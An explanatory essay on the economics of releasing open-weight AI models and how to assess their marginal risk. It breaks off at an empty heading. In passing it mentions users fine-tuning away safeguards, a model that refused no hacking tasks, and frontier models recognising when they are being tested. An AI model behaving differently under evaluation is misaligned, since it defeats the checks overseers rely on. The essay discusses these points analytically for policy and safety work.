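# Why companies release open-weight AI models, and what their motives mean for safety

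## What open weights are and why a company would give a model away

An open-weight model is an AI model whose learned parameters, called weights, anyone can download, run and modify. Examples include Meta's Llama, Alibaba's Qwen and OpenAI's gpt-oss. ChatGPT and Claude run on closed models, whose owners keep the weights and sell access. More than half of the foundation models (large general-purpose models) on the market in 2025 were open-weight, according to the OECD's *AI openness*.

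Training an open-weight model costs a great deal, and most of the people who use it pay its developer nothing. Matt Garman, who runs Amazon's cloud business, told analysts in 2025, "If I spent billions to build it, I wouldn't give it away" (quoted by the analyst firm RedMonk in *How to Think About Open Weight Models*, September 2026). Many companies do give models away, and the usual explanation is that they earn their money on something else, such as chips, cloud computing or advertising, which sells better when models are cheap. This matters for safety because nobody can recall weights once they are released, and a company that chooses what to release for commercial gain may not base that choice on an assessment of the risks.

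### Weights, training and running

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and calculates which token is likely to come next. The weights are the numbers in that calculation. McGraw Hill's *Why AI’s Biggest Players Want Open-Weight AI*, a teaching article from August 2026, compares them to millions or billions of adjustable dials. During training, the developer's software gives the model a stretch of text, compares its prediction with the token that came next, and adjusts each weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. It repeats this over trillions of tokens of text, which takes many chips.

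Running a trained model does not change its weights, but it takes computing power every time somebody asks a question. The developer pays for training once, while whoever hosts the model pays each time it runs. Somebody who downloads free weights therefore still has to buy or rent machines, and most of the commercial argument for open weights starts from this continuing cost.

The owner of a closed model hosts it. Customers send requests through an app or a paid interface, and the owner can monitor and filter those requests, change the model or cut a customer off. A 2024 report by the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) described how releasing the weights removes this control. Users can fine-tune the model, meaning train it further for their own purposes, and some will do so to remove its safeguards. The developer can no longer see or moderate what they do.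 Users can also run the model on their own machines without showing their data to anyone, which suits a hospital or a bank but also hides misuse. Users of closed models also find prompts that bypass the safeguards, but the owners can at least respond.

Releasing a model's weights is also not enough to make it open source. *The Open Source AI Definition* requires the code that produced the weights and information about the training data as well. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, publishes it. The Initiative's 2026 article *Open Weights Are Good. Open Source Is Better* describes an experiment that would have been impossible with weights alone. Researchers inserted new facts into the training data of Olmo, a fully open model from the research institute Ai2, and tracked how the model memorised and forgot them.

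In a 2026 statement on AI openness, the G7's digital ministers also distinguished models by licence. They use "Open Weights AI" only for models whose licence has no restrictions, and "Weights Available AI" for models whose licence limits commercial use, geography or purpose. People usually call both open-weight. Companies have commercial reasons for these restrictions, which depend on how a free model makes money.

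### Cheap complements

Two goods are substitutes if people buy one instead of the other, and complements if people buy them together. Two models of similar quality are substitutes, while a model and the computing power needed to run it are complements.

Joel Spolsky, a software developer and former Microsoft manager, used this distinction in his 2002 essay *Strategy Letter V* to explain why large listed companies paid programmers to write software that anyone could get for free. Demand for a product rises when the prices of its complements fall. For example, cheaper flights to Miami increase demand for hotel rooms there. So a company gains if its product's complements sell at what Spolsky called the commodity price, the price that results when many competitors offer indistinguishable goods.

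Spolsky's best example is Microsoft. When it licensed its operating system to IBM for the first PC, it made sure the licence was not exclusive, so it could also license the system to the hundreds of manufacturers who copied IBM's machine. Those manufacturers competed away their margins, PCs became cheap, and every PC needed an operating system. Spolsky says IBM later spent money on open-source software for the same reason. It was becoming a consultancy, and clients who pay less for business software need consultants more and have more money to spend on them. The idea was probably not original to Spolsky. *Laws of Tech*, an essay on gwern.net, traces it to *Information Rules*, a 1999 book by the economists Carl Shapiro and Hal Varian.

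### The arithmetic

A small example shows how much a free model can be worth to a company that does not sell models. Suppose each buyer needs one unit of a model and one unit of computing, and cares only about what the two cost together. The number of buyers is

Q = 100 − (price of model) − (price of computing).

Neither product costs anything per unit to supply. One company sells the model, another the computing.

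If the model costs 40 and computing costs *p*, there are 60 − *p* buyers, and the computing seller earns *p* × (60 − *p*), which is largest at *p* = 30. If a free model of the same quality appears, the computing seller earns *p* × (100 − *p*), which is largest at *p* = 50.

| | Model costs 40 | Model is free |
|---|---|---|
| Best price for computing | 30 | 50 |
| Total price to the buyer | 70 | 50 |
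| Buyers | 30 | 50 |
| Computing seller's profit | 900 | 2,500 |
| Model seller's profit | 1,200 | 0 |

The computing seller gains 1,600. It would pay any sum up to that to have a good free model created, and would gain more if someone else paid. The model seller loses 1,200. Buyers gain too, because two sellers had each been adding a margin without regard to the other's lost sales, and now only one does. The result doesn't depend much on the model's price being 40. If both sellers choose their best price against the other's, each charges 33⅓ and earns about 1,111, and the free model is worth about 1,389 to the computing seller.

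This sum leaves out harm to outsiders. If a criminal uses the free model to break into a hospital's network, the hospital's loss does not reduce the 1,600 unless a court, a regulator or angry customers cost the company money as a result.

### When the strategy pays

The gain shrinks, sometimes to nothing, under different assumptions. The company has to make its profit on something other than the model. A company that sold both products would already charge 50 for the pair and earn 2,500, so it would gain nothing by setting the model's price to zero. The complement must also sell for more than it costs to provide. If ten identical sellers of computing compete its price down to cost, a free model brings in more buyers but no profit for any of the sellers.

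The free model only has to be good enough to push prices down, not the best. Suppose buyers would pay 10 more for the rival's model than for the free one. The rival can then charge at most 10. The computing seller's best price is 45, which earns it a profit of 2,025, or 1,125 more than it would earn without the free model. If buyers would pay 20 more for the rival's model, the gain is 700, and if they would pay 40 more, it is zero. In all these cases, the free model limits what the rival can charge even if the rival keeps all its customers.

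Whether open-weight models meet this standard depends on the task. RedMonk judged that some time between April and August 2026 they reached the level at which closed models had become much more useful in November 2025, though the best closed models were still ahead. An OECD paper for the G7 put open models at about 90% of the performance of closed ones, according to Digital Watch's *OECD links AI openness to innovation and economic growth*. Neither comparison measures what the gap is worth to a customer. A 10% lower benchmark score might not matter to a firm sorting invoices but might matter a great deal to one writing security software. Habit matters too. Spolsky pointed out that people stuck with Microsoft Office even when a rival was free, because switching was a nuisance. Switching between AI models is getting easier because developers increasingly put a layer of software between the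 model and their own tools, as McGraw Hill describes, which lets them replace one model with another.

Finally, the company has to keep enough of the gain. Anyone with the machines can host free weights, including rival sellers of computing. If the price of computing stays at 50, the company in the example needs 36% of all sales to earn the 900 it started with. Below that share, it earns less than before while its competitors profit from the release, and it still has to pay for training the model. Competition among hosts would lower the price of computing, which would raise the share the company needs.

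### What a restrictive licence is for

A licence can protect that share. Under a revenue-threshold licence, small users pay nothing, while companies above a set revenue must negotiate a separate deal. Thousands of small developers can then build on the model and buy computing to run it, but the few rivals large enough to host it at scale must pay for the right to do so. Suppose that without restrictions rival hosts would take 80% of the sales in the example. The company would be left with 500, 400 less than it earned before the free model. If a licence holds the rivals to 40%, the company keeps 1,500, a gain of 600 before the cost of training.

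Some licences also forbid distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs. RedMonk treats these clauses as a defence against competitors, which seems right because they stop a rival from using the free model to build a better one of its own.

Licence restrictions make a model less valuable to customers who worry about having to pay later or who want to choose their own host, and this widens the quality gap that lets a rival charge more. The restrictions may also be legally weak. RedMonk notes that courts have not settled whether copyright covers weights at all, and NTIA warned that licence terms on use can be hard to enforce. A revenue threshold does nothing for safety, because it binds a large cloud company but not a lone attacker. A developer that sets one has competitors in mind, though it may have other motives too.

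### Charging one group to subsidise another

In the computing example, the same buyer pays for both products, but a search engine or television channel gives its service free to one group and charges another. *Platform Competition in Two-Sided Markets* (2002), by Jean-Charles Rochet and Jean Tirole, develops the theory of such businesses and contrasts them with razors and blades. Someone buying a razor thinks about what the blades will cost, but a television viewer doesn't consider what her attention is worth to advertisers. The channel does consider it, so it has a reason to let her watch for free.

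*Two-Sided Markets* (Rochet and Tirole, 2005) defines a market as two-sided if the number of transactions depends on how the platform divides its total price between the groups, and not only on the total. The computing example is one-sided by that definition, because the number of transactions there depends only on the sum of the prices.

In the 2002 model, the number of transactions is the demand on one side multiplied by the demand on the other. Suppose 10 − *p* users take part at a price of *p* per transaction, 20 − *q* advertisers take part at a price of *q*, and the platform has no costs. If it charges each side 5, it gets 5 × 15 = 75 transactions and earns 750. If it charges users nothing and advertisers 10, it gets 10 × 10 = 100 transactions and earns 1,000. No other pair of prices earns more, so the platform does best by letting users take part for free.

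Android, Google's operating system for phones, is the example closest to open-weight AI. Google publishes the source code and lets phone makers use it for free. In *Android has created more choice, not less*, a 2018 blog post, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, wrote that the company had spent billions on Android and that the investment made sense because phone makers could preload Google's apps, some of which bring in revenue. Companies seldom state so plainly that they give one product away to make money from a complementary one. Pichai was defending Google against a fine that day and had reason to stress that free software needs funding, but his account fits Google's business. The company earned the vast majority of its revenue from its search engine, according to the European Commission's *Antitrust* (2018), the announcement of that fine.

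The Commission also described how Google kept the gain for itself. The Android code was open, but Google's app store was not, and phone makers regarded the store as indispensable. To get it, they had to preinstall Google's search app and browser and promise not to sell any devices running a version of Android that Google had not approved. Google also paid some large manufacturers and network operators to preinstall no other search app. In 2016 more than 95% of searches on Android devices went through Google, compared with under 25% on Windows phones, which came with Microsoft's Bing. People who chose a Windows phone may have differed from other buyers, but hardly by enough to explain that gap.

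Google argued that phone makers were free to use Android without its apps, as Amazon did for its Fire tablets, and that it needed the bundling to earn back its investment. The Commission rejected the second point, because the app store alone brought in billions a year and Google would have earned much of its search advertising revenue anyway. It did not object to open-source software itself. In July 2026 the Court of Justice of the European Union upheld a fine of about €4.1 billion (*Google Android*, 2026), slightly less than the original, after a lower court had struck out the part of the decision about exclusive payments.

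A company can open a product completely and still control the market around it if it also controls a second product that everybody needs. A developer of open-weight models could do this with a hosting service or the software that runs its chips, without needing a restrictive licence.

### Other reasons to give a model away

A company may also release weights because it trails the leader. It has few model sales to lose, and free models may win over developers and force the leader to lower its prices. While the company trails, its behaviour looks just like a complement strategy. Its motive should become clearer once it catches up, because a company that only wanted to catch up should then start charging, while one that wants cheap models to help its cloud business should keep releasing good ones. This test is imperfect, because the better a model is, the more sales its owner gives up by releasing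 it, and at some point those lost sales outweigh the gain to any complement.

Another motive is reputation, since an impressive release attracts press coverage and job applicants. But a company can get both from a model that forbids commercial use or is too unwieldy for most customers to run, and such a model would do little for sales of computing. A complement strategy, in which a company gives away a model to sell more computing, needs customers to use the model heavily. A company following that strategy can be expected to permit commercial use, update the model steadily, and work on making it run well on the company's own products.

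McGraw Hill lists outside contributions among Meta's reasons for releasing weights, since developers elsewhere may improve the technology for free. We would expect a company with this motive to publish its training code and data as well, because outsiders can do only so much without them, and to use their work in its next model. If the company never uses outside improvements, free labour was probably not its motive. A company can also seek free labour to help it sell another product. Spolsky thought Netscape opened the code of its web browser partly so that outsiders would lower the cost of a product it was already giving away to sell server software.

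A company might also release a model because it believes AI ought to be open. That belief should be most visible when openness costs the company money, either because it releases the product that earns its profit or because it keeps releasing models after the complementary business has gone. A company following a complement strategy would give away one product and charge for another, and would change which product is free when its source of profit changed. Google's open code and closed app store fit that pattern well.

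Spolsky's own examples give reason for caution about the complement explanation, which can easily be made to fit after the fact. Sun Microsystems sold computers, yet it promoted the programming language Java, which let software run on anybody's computer and so made Sun's own easier to replace. Spolsky attributed this to anger at Microsoft. He conceded that Netscape's managers may have had no strategy and just followed their programmers. When AOL Time Warner bought Netscape and dropped the server software that the free browser was supposed to help sell, he found a new complement for the browser in the buyer's entertainment business. A large company sells so many things that one of them will nearly always complement whatever it gives away. The explanation is testable only if somebody names the complement beforehand and says which products the company will keep closed.

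## Economic models of the decision to release

Economists asked why companies give software away long before anyone released a language model. In *Some Simple Economics of Open Source* (2002), Josh Lerner and Jean Tirole argued that contributing to projects such as Linux, often without pay, helps programmers' reputations and job prospects, because anyone can inspect open code and see who wrote it. They expected a company to release its own code only where the extra profit on a complementary product exceeds what the company could have earned by selling the code. They thought this most likely for companies that were too small to compete in the market for the code or had fallen far behind its leader, since these would give up little profit by releasing it.

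According to *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026), sellers of closed software responded to free rivals by moving into complements such as managed databases, security and consulting, and they often adopted open-source software themselves.

A programmer who fixes a bug in Linux improves Linux itself, but somebody who fine-tunes an AI model such as Meta's Llama produces a separate model and leaves the original weights unchanged. *Competing for the Future of AI* (Jamison and Yu, 2026) points out that the original developer benefits only indirectly, by using what outsiders have learned when it trains its next model.

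### When a complementary service pays for the model

Leisten's *Open (?) AI* (2025) applies the complement argument to AI. As Jamison and Yu describe it, the paper assumes that an open developer gives its AI model away and earns money from a complementary service, such as hosting or partnerships with large businesses, while a closed developer sells access to the model and its applications. Opening the model can be more profitable if the service earns enough and if free access leads outsiders to build more applications, which raises demand for the service.

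A made-up example shows why opening a model is profitable only if it attracts extra applications and the developer earns enough from services. Suppose a closed model attracts 20 applications, each of which pays 30 for access and brings in another 10 of profit on services, so the developer earns 800. If the developer opens the model, 60 applications use it, pay nothing for access and bring in 10 each, so it earns 600, less than if it stayed closed. With a service profit of 15 per application, either choice earns 900, and above 15 opening earns more. But if opening attracted no extra applications, the developer would earn less because it would lose its access fees, however profitable its services were.

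Sellers of closed models also sell services, so only the additional service profit from releasing a model openly counts as a reason to release it. *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* (2023) notes that some open models are easy to use only with the developer's own hosting, which is one way for the developer to keep that profit. It also notes that OpenAI was selling dedicated computing capacity and engineering support for its closed models.

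Hosting alone may earn too little to justify developing an expensive model. In early 2026, Eastwood's *AI open models have benefits. So why aren't they more widely used?* reported that closed models had about 80% of usage and cost users six times as much as open ones on average. If those averages hold, open models accounted for about 4% of users' spending, split among many hosts. A developer could still meet Leisten's condition if it had a more lucrative complement or expected the market to grow.

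### Choosing a fee and a degree of openness

In Leisten's economic model, a developer either opens its AI model or keeps it closed. In *The Economics of AI Foundation Models*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2025) let the developer choose how open to be and ask how a future competitor changes that choice. They revised their economic model in November 2026.

The economic model has three companies and two periods. An incumbent developer sells access to its AI model. A deployer, an independent company, adapts that AI model into an application for end users, as the programming tool Cursor does with models from several developers. In the second period, an entrant offers the deployer a competing AI model of similar underlying quality. The paper's main real-world example is Alibaba, which releases Qwen weights and also charges companies to run Qwen on its cloud.

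Openness here means everything that makes a model cheaper to adapt, including weights, documentation, tools and licence terms. If the deployer puts in effort *Q*, adapting the model costs it

*cQ*² / (1 + *η*),

where *η* is openness and *c* is a constant. More effort makes a better application, which people use more.

In the first period, the incumbent chooses a level of openness and either a high or a low fee per unit of use. The deployer then chooses how much effort to put in, and puts in more if the fee is low or the model is open. By using the model, the deployer's staff also learn how it behaves and where it fails, which makes it cheaper for them to adapt models from the same family later. The strength of this learning is *k*.

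In the second period the entrant charges the low fee, and the incumbent has to match it. Both now make their models as open as possible, because there is no third period in which that could help a competitor. If the deployer stays with the incumbent, its learning divides its adaptation cost by 1 + *kQ*₁, where *Q*₁ is its first-period effort. If it switches, the cost is divided by 1 + *η*₁ instead, because tools and knowledge that the incumbent made public in the first period also help with adapting the entrant's model. So the deployer stays if

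*kQ*₁ ≥ *η*₁.

First-period openness raises both sides, since it encourages use but also helps the entrant. A low first-period fee raises only the left side.

The incumbent's best choice is always one of three strategies. Xu and colleagues call them Harvest, Defend and Dominate:

- Harvest combines the high fee with full openness. The incumbent earns what it can in the first period and lets the deployer go.
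- Defend keeps the high fee but restricts openness just enough to keep the deployer.
- Dominate uses the low fee to encourage heavy use. The deployer learns so much about the model that the incumbent can be fairly open without losing it.

The table applies the paper's formulas to the values used for its main illustration. The deployer earns 5 per unit of use, the fee is 2.5 or 0.5, and openness can range from 0 to 1.5.

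| Strength of learning (*k*) | Profit from Harvest | Profit from Defend | Profit from Dominate | Openness chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 7.8 | 6.8 | 5.1 | 1.50 |
| 0.20 | 7.8 | 7.9 | 7.2 | 0.33 |
| 0.25 | 7.8 | 8.6 | 9.0 | 1.29 |

When learning is weak, the incumbent could keep the deployer only by disclosing very little, which would lose it too many sales in the first period. It therefore opens fully. When *k* reaches about 0.19, the deployer's future business becomes worth protecting, and openness drops from 1.5 to about 0.3. Openness then rises slowly with *k*, because a deployer with more to lose by switching will stay even if the incumbent's openness helps the entrant more. When *k* reaches about 0.24, the incumbent cuts its fee, usage grows, and openness jumps to about 1.1.

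### When compulsory openness backfires

If a government requires full openness in the first period, the incumbent always loses the deployer within the range that Xu and colleagues study, so it has no reason to charge a low fee. An incumbent that was already harvesting does not change its behavior. One that was defending has to open its model while charging the same fee, which increases total welfare. One that was dominating raises its fee. The deployer may then do less in the first period, although it gains in the second because the entrant's model is cheaper to adapt. Total welfare falls if the loss is larger than the gain, which Xu and colleagues call an openness trap.

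Their formulas also give the size of the effect on welfare, defined here as the companies' profits plus the benefit to users. With the values used in the table, the requirement raises welfare from about 56 to 154 when *k* is 0.20 and from 145 to 154 when *k* is 0.25, but lowers it from 159 to 154 when *k* is 0.26. The trap exists only when *k* is between about 0.257 and 0.267, the upper limit of the range, and it lowers welfare by less than 9%. With these values, compulsory openness helps the customers of a defending incumbent far more than it harms those of a dominating one, though other values could give a different balance.

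The trap is also sensitive to the model's assumptions. In a variant with a high fee of 2.25, Xu and colleagues find that it disappears at a *k* of 0.26 if each unit of use also costs the deployer 0.25 in computing, which is 5% of its revenue. It can disappear as well if part of what the deployer has learned carries over to the entrant's model. Such carryover seems increasingly realistic now that developers put a layer of software between a model and their own tools.

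A bigger problem with applying the theory to open weights is that it leaves out self-hosting and rival hosts. A deployer that faces a high fee for a fully open model could download the weights and run them elsewhere, so Harvest would be hard to sustain. The theory fits documentation and tools better than weights. It also leaves out the incumbent's other revenues, and therefore most of the complement strategy. It comes closest to that strategy in a variant where the incumbent and the deployer merge. The merged company earns its money from the application, which has to use the incumbent's model, and it chooses full openness because it has no separate deployer to lose as a customer.

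*Modeling the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation* (Qiu, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) addresses the related question of how a regulator's definition of open source affects what developers do.

### Estimates from Hugging Face

Jamison and Yu try to measure the motives for openness with data from Hugging Face, a website where developers publish models. They cover 95 models from Meta, Mistral, DeepSeek, OpenAI and Alibaba's Qwen team between July 2023 and October 2025. For each model, they count the outside developers who built on it each month and add its price and its score on an intelligence benchmark.

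The study's openness index averages six scores, each 0, 0.5 or 1, for weights, licence, training data, architecture, ease of fine-tuning and ease of running the model. Every model in the sample scores 1 for weights. The study can therefore explain why Meta's small Llama 3.2 model scores 0.92 and DeepSeek's R1 scores 0.42, but not why a company releases weights at all.

The index has other weaknesses. A model loses points if it needs extreme hardware, so a large model can count as less open just because of its size. Large models also tend to be better, which could make openness appear to fall with quality even if companies treated all their models alike. At least one score also looks wrong. Jamison and Yu give R1 half a point for its licence, but R1 has the permissive MIT licence, as Xu and colleagues note, and that earns a full point under the index's rules.

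The analysis uses a structural model, which starts from assumptions about how companies decide and finds the parameter values that best fit the observed choices. In the first stage, companies choose how open to make their AI models. In the second, outside developers choose which AI model to build on. Having more outside developers improves a company's next AI model, which in turn attracts more developers.

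The second-stage estimates are more direct. Greater openness is associated with more adoption for weaker models, but the effect shrinks as quality rises and turns negative at a benchmark score of about 0.43. The median score in the data is 0.17 and the highest is 0.575. Jamison and Yu suggest that outsiders cannot afford to run the best models themselves, so they benefit less from those models being open.

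They also find that having a hundred more outside developers is associated with a score about 0.05 higher for the next model. That would be a large effect, but the estimate comes from only 62 pairs of successive models. A company that invests heavily in a model family may attract more developers and also build a better successor, without learning anything from those developers.

To compare motives, Jamison and Yu assume that each owner opens its model until a little more openness would cost as much as it brings in. The return has a short-run part, the value of extra adoption now, and a long-run part, the value of a better model later. They estimate that the short-run part covers less than half of the cost, and conclude that owners open their models mainly to have better models later.

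The paper, however, inferred the costs rather than observing them. It assumed that each adopter is worth 2.5 to the owner in the short run and picked the cost curve that best reproduced the observed levels of openness. It then used those costs to estimate what an adopter is worth, and got 0.03. Feeding this figure back into the first step did not produce a stable answer. Starting from 1 or 5 instead of 2.5 changed the estimated costs enormously, though the model still needed a long-run term to explain the choices. The paper acknowledges that the long-run term is close to a rescaled version of the short-run one, so the two are hard to separate with any data. The finding that short-run benefits cover less than half of the costs is therefore better read as a result of the model than as a measurement.

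### Knowledge or complement profits?

Even if the long-run part is as large as Jamison and Yu estimate, it may not consist of knowledge gained from outsiders. They have no data on the owners' revenues, and their definition of the long-run term includes future income from complementary services. Alibaba, for example, might use what it learns from people who fine-tune Qwen to improve the model and sell more cloud computing, in which case the knowledge would be a means to complement profits.

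Sales of the complement could also account for all of the benefit of openness. A start-up that builds on a free Qwen model today may buy a lot of computing from Alibaba in two years, even if Alibaba never learns anything from the start-up. The equations have no separate term for that income. In them, openness affects the future only through the quality of the next model, and service revenue per adopter does not depend on how open the current model is. Some of the delayed sales could therefore appear in the estimates as the value of a better model.

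The results by company are compatible with this. Of the four model families analysed separately, which do not include OpenAI's, only Qwen has a clearly positive short-run return, and its owner runs a large cloud business. Jamison and Yu attribute that return to an effort to win market share quickly. The estimate for DeepSeek is too imprecise to support any conclusion about its motives.

Settling the matter would require evidence that a company could supply but Hugging Face cannot. It would have to show whether customers who start with the free model later buy more of the company's other products than similar customers who don't, and whether the company's engineers use outsiders' data and methods in the next model. Without that evidence, the estimates support the view that companies expect a later return, but are little help in identifying its source.

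### Which companies open their models

Habibi's *Open Sourcing GPTs* (2025) models the decision as a choice between faster technological progress and immediate income from selling access. Outsiders improve an open model, and the owner benefits through its own applications that can use the improved technology. A company with few such applications gains little from this progress and prefers to sell access. If a company owns nearly all the applications, few outsiders have a reason to contribute. Companies with a significant but not overwhelming share of the applications gain the most from opening their models.

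This puts a limit on the complement argument. Owning more complementary products makes a company more eager to open its model, but only up to a point, at least if it wants outsiders' help. A company that only wants cheap models to boost its chip sales does not depend on that help, so the limit applies less clearly to it.

Habibi also notes that as language models improved, some major technology firms began to restrict access to theirs and charge for it, while expressing concern about the dangers of releasing advanced models. Jamison and Yu report that Habibi found the incentive to open a model may weaken as it approaches the technological frontier. A company protecting its sales would restrict access as its models improved.

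Concern about safety could also lead companies to hold back their best models, because better models are often more dangerous. This general pattern is therefore weak evidence for either motive. The motives are easier to distinguish in particular cases. A company worried about risk should hold back a model that is unusually good at hacking even if it would sell poorly, while a company protecting its sales should hold back whatever customers will pay for.

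### Adding harm to outsiders

As far as their authors or Jamison and Yu describe them, none of these theories counts harm to people other than the developer and its customers. The downsides of openness in Jamison and Yu are imitation and competition. The developers in Leisten's and Habibi's models weigh different sources of their own profit. Xu and colleagues define welfare as profits plus the benefit to users and leave safety to what they call "a full policy evaluation".

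This omission may not matter much for predicting what a company will do, since a company has little financial reason to avoid harm it never pays for. But the omission can completely change conclusions about whether a release or an openness requirement is good for society.

The pricing example from the previous section can include such harm. In that example, a free model increased the computing seller's profit by 1,600 and cost the model seller 1,200. Buyers' surplus, the difference between the most they would have paid and what they did pay, rose by 800, from 450 to 1,250, because more of them bought and they paid less. The sellers and buyers together gained 1,200.

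Now suppose the computing seller must spend 1,000 to make the free model. Its gain falls to 600, and society's to 200. Also suppose that the release causes external harm that would not otherwise have happened, and that the computing seller bears 5% of it through lawsuits, fines and lost customers.

| | External harm of 100 | External harm of 3,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Computing seller's gain before harm | 600 | 600 |
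| Its 5% share of the harm | 5 | 150 |
| Computing seller's net gain | 595 | 450 |
| Society's gain before harm | 200 | 200 |
| Society's net gain | 100 | −2,800 |

The company releases the model in both cases. The release is good for society if the harm is 100 and very bad if it is 3,000, yet the company's own gain differs by only 145. Its decision would change only if the harm exceeded 12,000. The company's motive is to sell computing in every case, so judging whether the release was harmful requires an estimate of the harm itself.

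Making the computing seller pay for more of the damage would help. If the harm were 3,000, it would keep the model closed if it had to pay for more than 20% of that harm. But even if it had to pay for all of the harm, it would release the model whenever the harm was below 600, while a release makes society worse off whenever the harm is above 200. These thresholds differ because the computing seller has no reason to consider the model seller's lost profit.

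A company can also release too little. If rival hosts took 40% of the computing sales at the same price, the company would gain only 600 from the free model. The model costs 1,000 to make, so the company would not make it, even though society would gain from it if the harm were 100.

The seller of the closed model would pay up to 1,200 to prevent the release. It would have the same financial reason to warn of the dangers whether the harm was 3,000 or 100.

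## What a risk assessment of downloadable weights has to show

The external harms of 100 and 3,000 in that example are made up. To estimate the harm from a real release, a developer has to predict what strangers will do with the model over several years, and it cannot intervene if the prediction is wrong.

### After the download

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) points out that nobody can recall released weights, so users can keep sharing copies even if the developer objects. The same happened with ARTEX, a free program that directs language models to break into computer networks. Its developer said it was for authorised security testing and withdrew it in October 2026 after reports of abuse. Copies and modified versions stayed in circulation, according to the FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework*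 (2026).

A developer can regain some ability to detect misuse by working with companies that specialise in hosting models, since they know which models their customers use. But an attacker who expects this can run the model on their own machine.

Outsiders can also remove many of a model's safeguards, and some models have few to begin with. GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, refused none of the hacking and hazardous biology tasks that the nonprofit SaferAI gave it, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

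Testing only the version the developer ships can badly understate the risk. An assessment has to measure what the model can do without its safeguards, after further training for a harmful task, and with the software attackers are likely to connect to it. OpenAI attempted a worst-case test of this kind before releasing gpt-oss.

Even a thorough test can go out of date, because new software can make an old model more dangerous. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) proposes explicit triggers for re-evaluating a model after release. It also notes that the most advanced models increasingly recognise when they are being tested, which makes the first evaluation less reliable. A company cannot recall released weights, but a second evaluation can warn defenders and inform the decision about the next model.

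### Measuring marginal risk

An assessment should estimate marginal risk, which is the risk a release adds beyond the risk from existing models and other tools. Criminals were breaking into networks and faking photographs long before anyone released a language model. A model that only repeats Wikipedia's information about a virus adds almost no marginal risk, even if its answers look alarming.

Kapoor and colleagues divide the assessment into six steps. In early 2024 they tried them on two kinds of misuse:

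| Step | Finding software flaws automatically | Making fake intimate images of real people |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Identify the threat | Individual hackers, small groups and states look for flaws to exploit | Individuals and online groups target people they know and public figures |
| 2. Existing risk without open models | Attackers already have automated tools | Photo editors and face-swapping software already produce such images |
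| 3. Existing defences | Defenders use similar tools to find and fix flaws first, and pay outsiders to report them | Platforms can remove images, but the software is widespread |
| 4. Evidence of marginal risk | No known case of attackers succeeding with open models | Vast numbers of images, made more easily and of specific people, with documented victims |
| 5. Ease of defending against the new risk | Defenders can use AI too and have better access to their own systems | Many models run on a phone or laptop, so containing them is not feasible |
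| 6. Uncertainties and assumptions | Defenders will keep better access to the best tools and will invest in using them | People will go on misusing the released models even if later ones are safer |

They concluded that the marginal risk was low in the first case and considerable in the second. They also graded seven earlier studies of misuse against the six steps and found only one complete. An incomplete study may still be right about the danger, but it cannot show by itself that open models increase that danger.

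The favourable verdict on software flaws depended on the assumptions in the last row, and by September 2026 these looked doubtful. Martin (2026) reported in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that David Chismon of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) had warned that defenders could not yet use AI as freely as attackers. Because Kapoor and colleagues wrote down their assumptions instead of publishing only a rating of "low", a reader can see which part of the analysis needs redoing.

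The method isn't enough to decide whether to release a model. As Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge, it provides no way to weigh benefits against marginal risk, and it covers only dangers people have already thought of.

### A series of small steps

Marginal risk depends on the baseline, and each new open model changes the baseline for the next. Suppose five open models appear over two years, and each raises expected annual external harm by 80 units. Every developer compares its model with the last open one and releases it if the added harm is below 100. All five models pass, and the total added harm reaches 400 units a year, although no developer approved an increase of more than 80.

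Imprecise tests make this worse. If a test cannot reliably distinguish a model from its slightly weaker predecessor, each developer can honestly report no measurable increase in risk, even as the total risk keeps growing.

One remedy is to compare every model with a fixed starting point, such as the situation before the first of the five releases. The second model would then exceed the limit, because total harm would reach 160. But blocking it would prevent only 80 of that 160, because the first model is already public. An assessment should report both the fixed comparison and the comparison with the previous model. The first shows how much danger the whole series has created, which a government needs to know when it plans defences, and the second shows how much harm one developer can still prevent.

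Comparing each model with the last one also works better if developers count only the benefits that each model adds. Suppose the first open model brings benefits of 200 a year and each later one adds 30, because users already have a free model that is nearly as good. The first release is worthwhile because its benefits of 200 exceed its harm of 80, but each later one does more harm than good. Together the five bring benefits of 320 and harm of 400. The later developers can justify their releases only by treating an 80-point increase in harm as negligible, or by claiming the benefits of open models in general while counting only the harm that their own model adds.

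Using a closed model as the point of comparison creates a different problem. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* reserves the most intensive evaluation for open models that surpass the best closed ones. An open model six months behind them would not qualify, however dangerous it was. A closed model also poses less risk than an equally capable open one if its owner can detect attackers and cut them off, and how much less depends on how well the owner does this. Kapoor and colleagues warn against assuming that closed models are safe, and their warning applies equally to claims made by the companies that sell them.

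### When a similar model is already public

Developers of open models can reply that withholding a model achieves little once others like it are available. Uren (2026) made a similar argument in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* about Claude Mythos Preview, a closed Anthropic model that is unusually good at hacking. He argued that restricting access to closed models matters much less if capable open ones are free to download.

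The reply is correct when the public model, after modification, is as good at the dangerous task as the one the developer is considering releasing. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, judged that GLM-5.2 probably had the strongest hacking ability of any open-weight model at its release but was still significantly less capable than the strongest closed US models. Its existence was therefore a good argument for releasing another model of the same ability, but a poor one for releasing the weights of Mythos Preview.

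The public model also has to be about as cheap to run. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK government's AI Security Institute compared costs on hacking tasks that two models could both solve every time. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and DeepSeek's V4-Pro cost $0.28. An attacker trying thousands of targets would care a great deal about that difference.

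Finally, the equivalent model has to be public already. If a release would cause 20 units of harm a month and a rival will publish a similar model in five months, releasing now adds 100 units, or more if defenders could have used those months to fix their systems. Two developers who each expect the other to release can also both count their own marginal risk as zero, although neither model would be public if both waited. A rival's announced release date is reasonable evidence that an equivalent model is coming, but a general belief that somebody will release one soon is much weaker evidence.

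### Leaving dangerous material out of training

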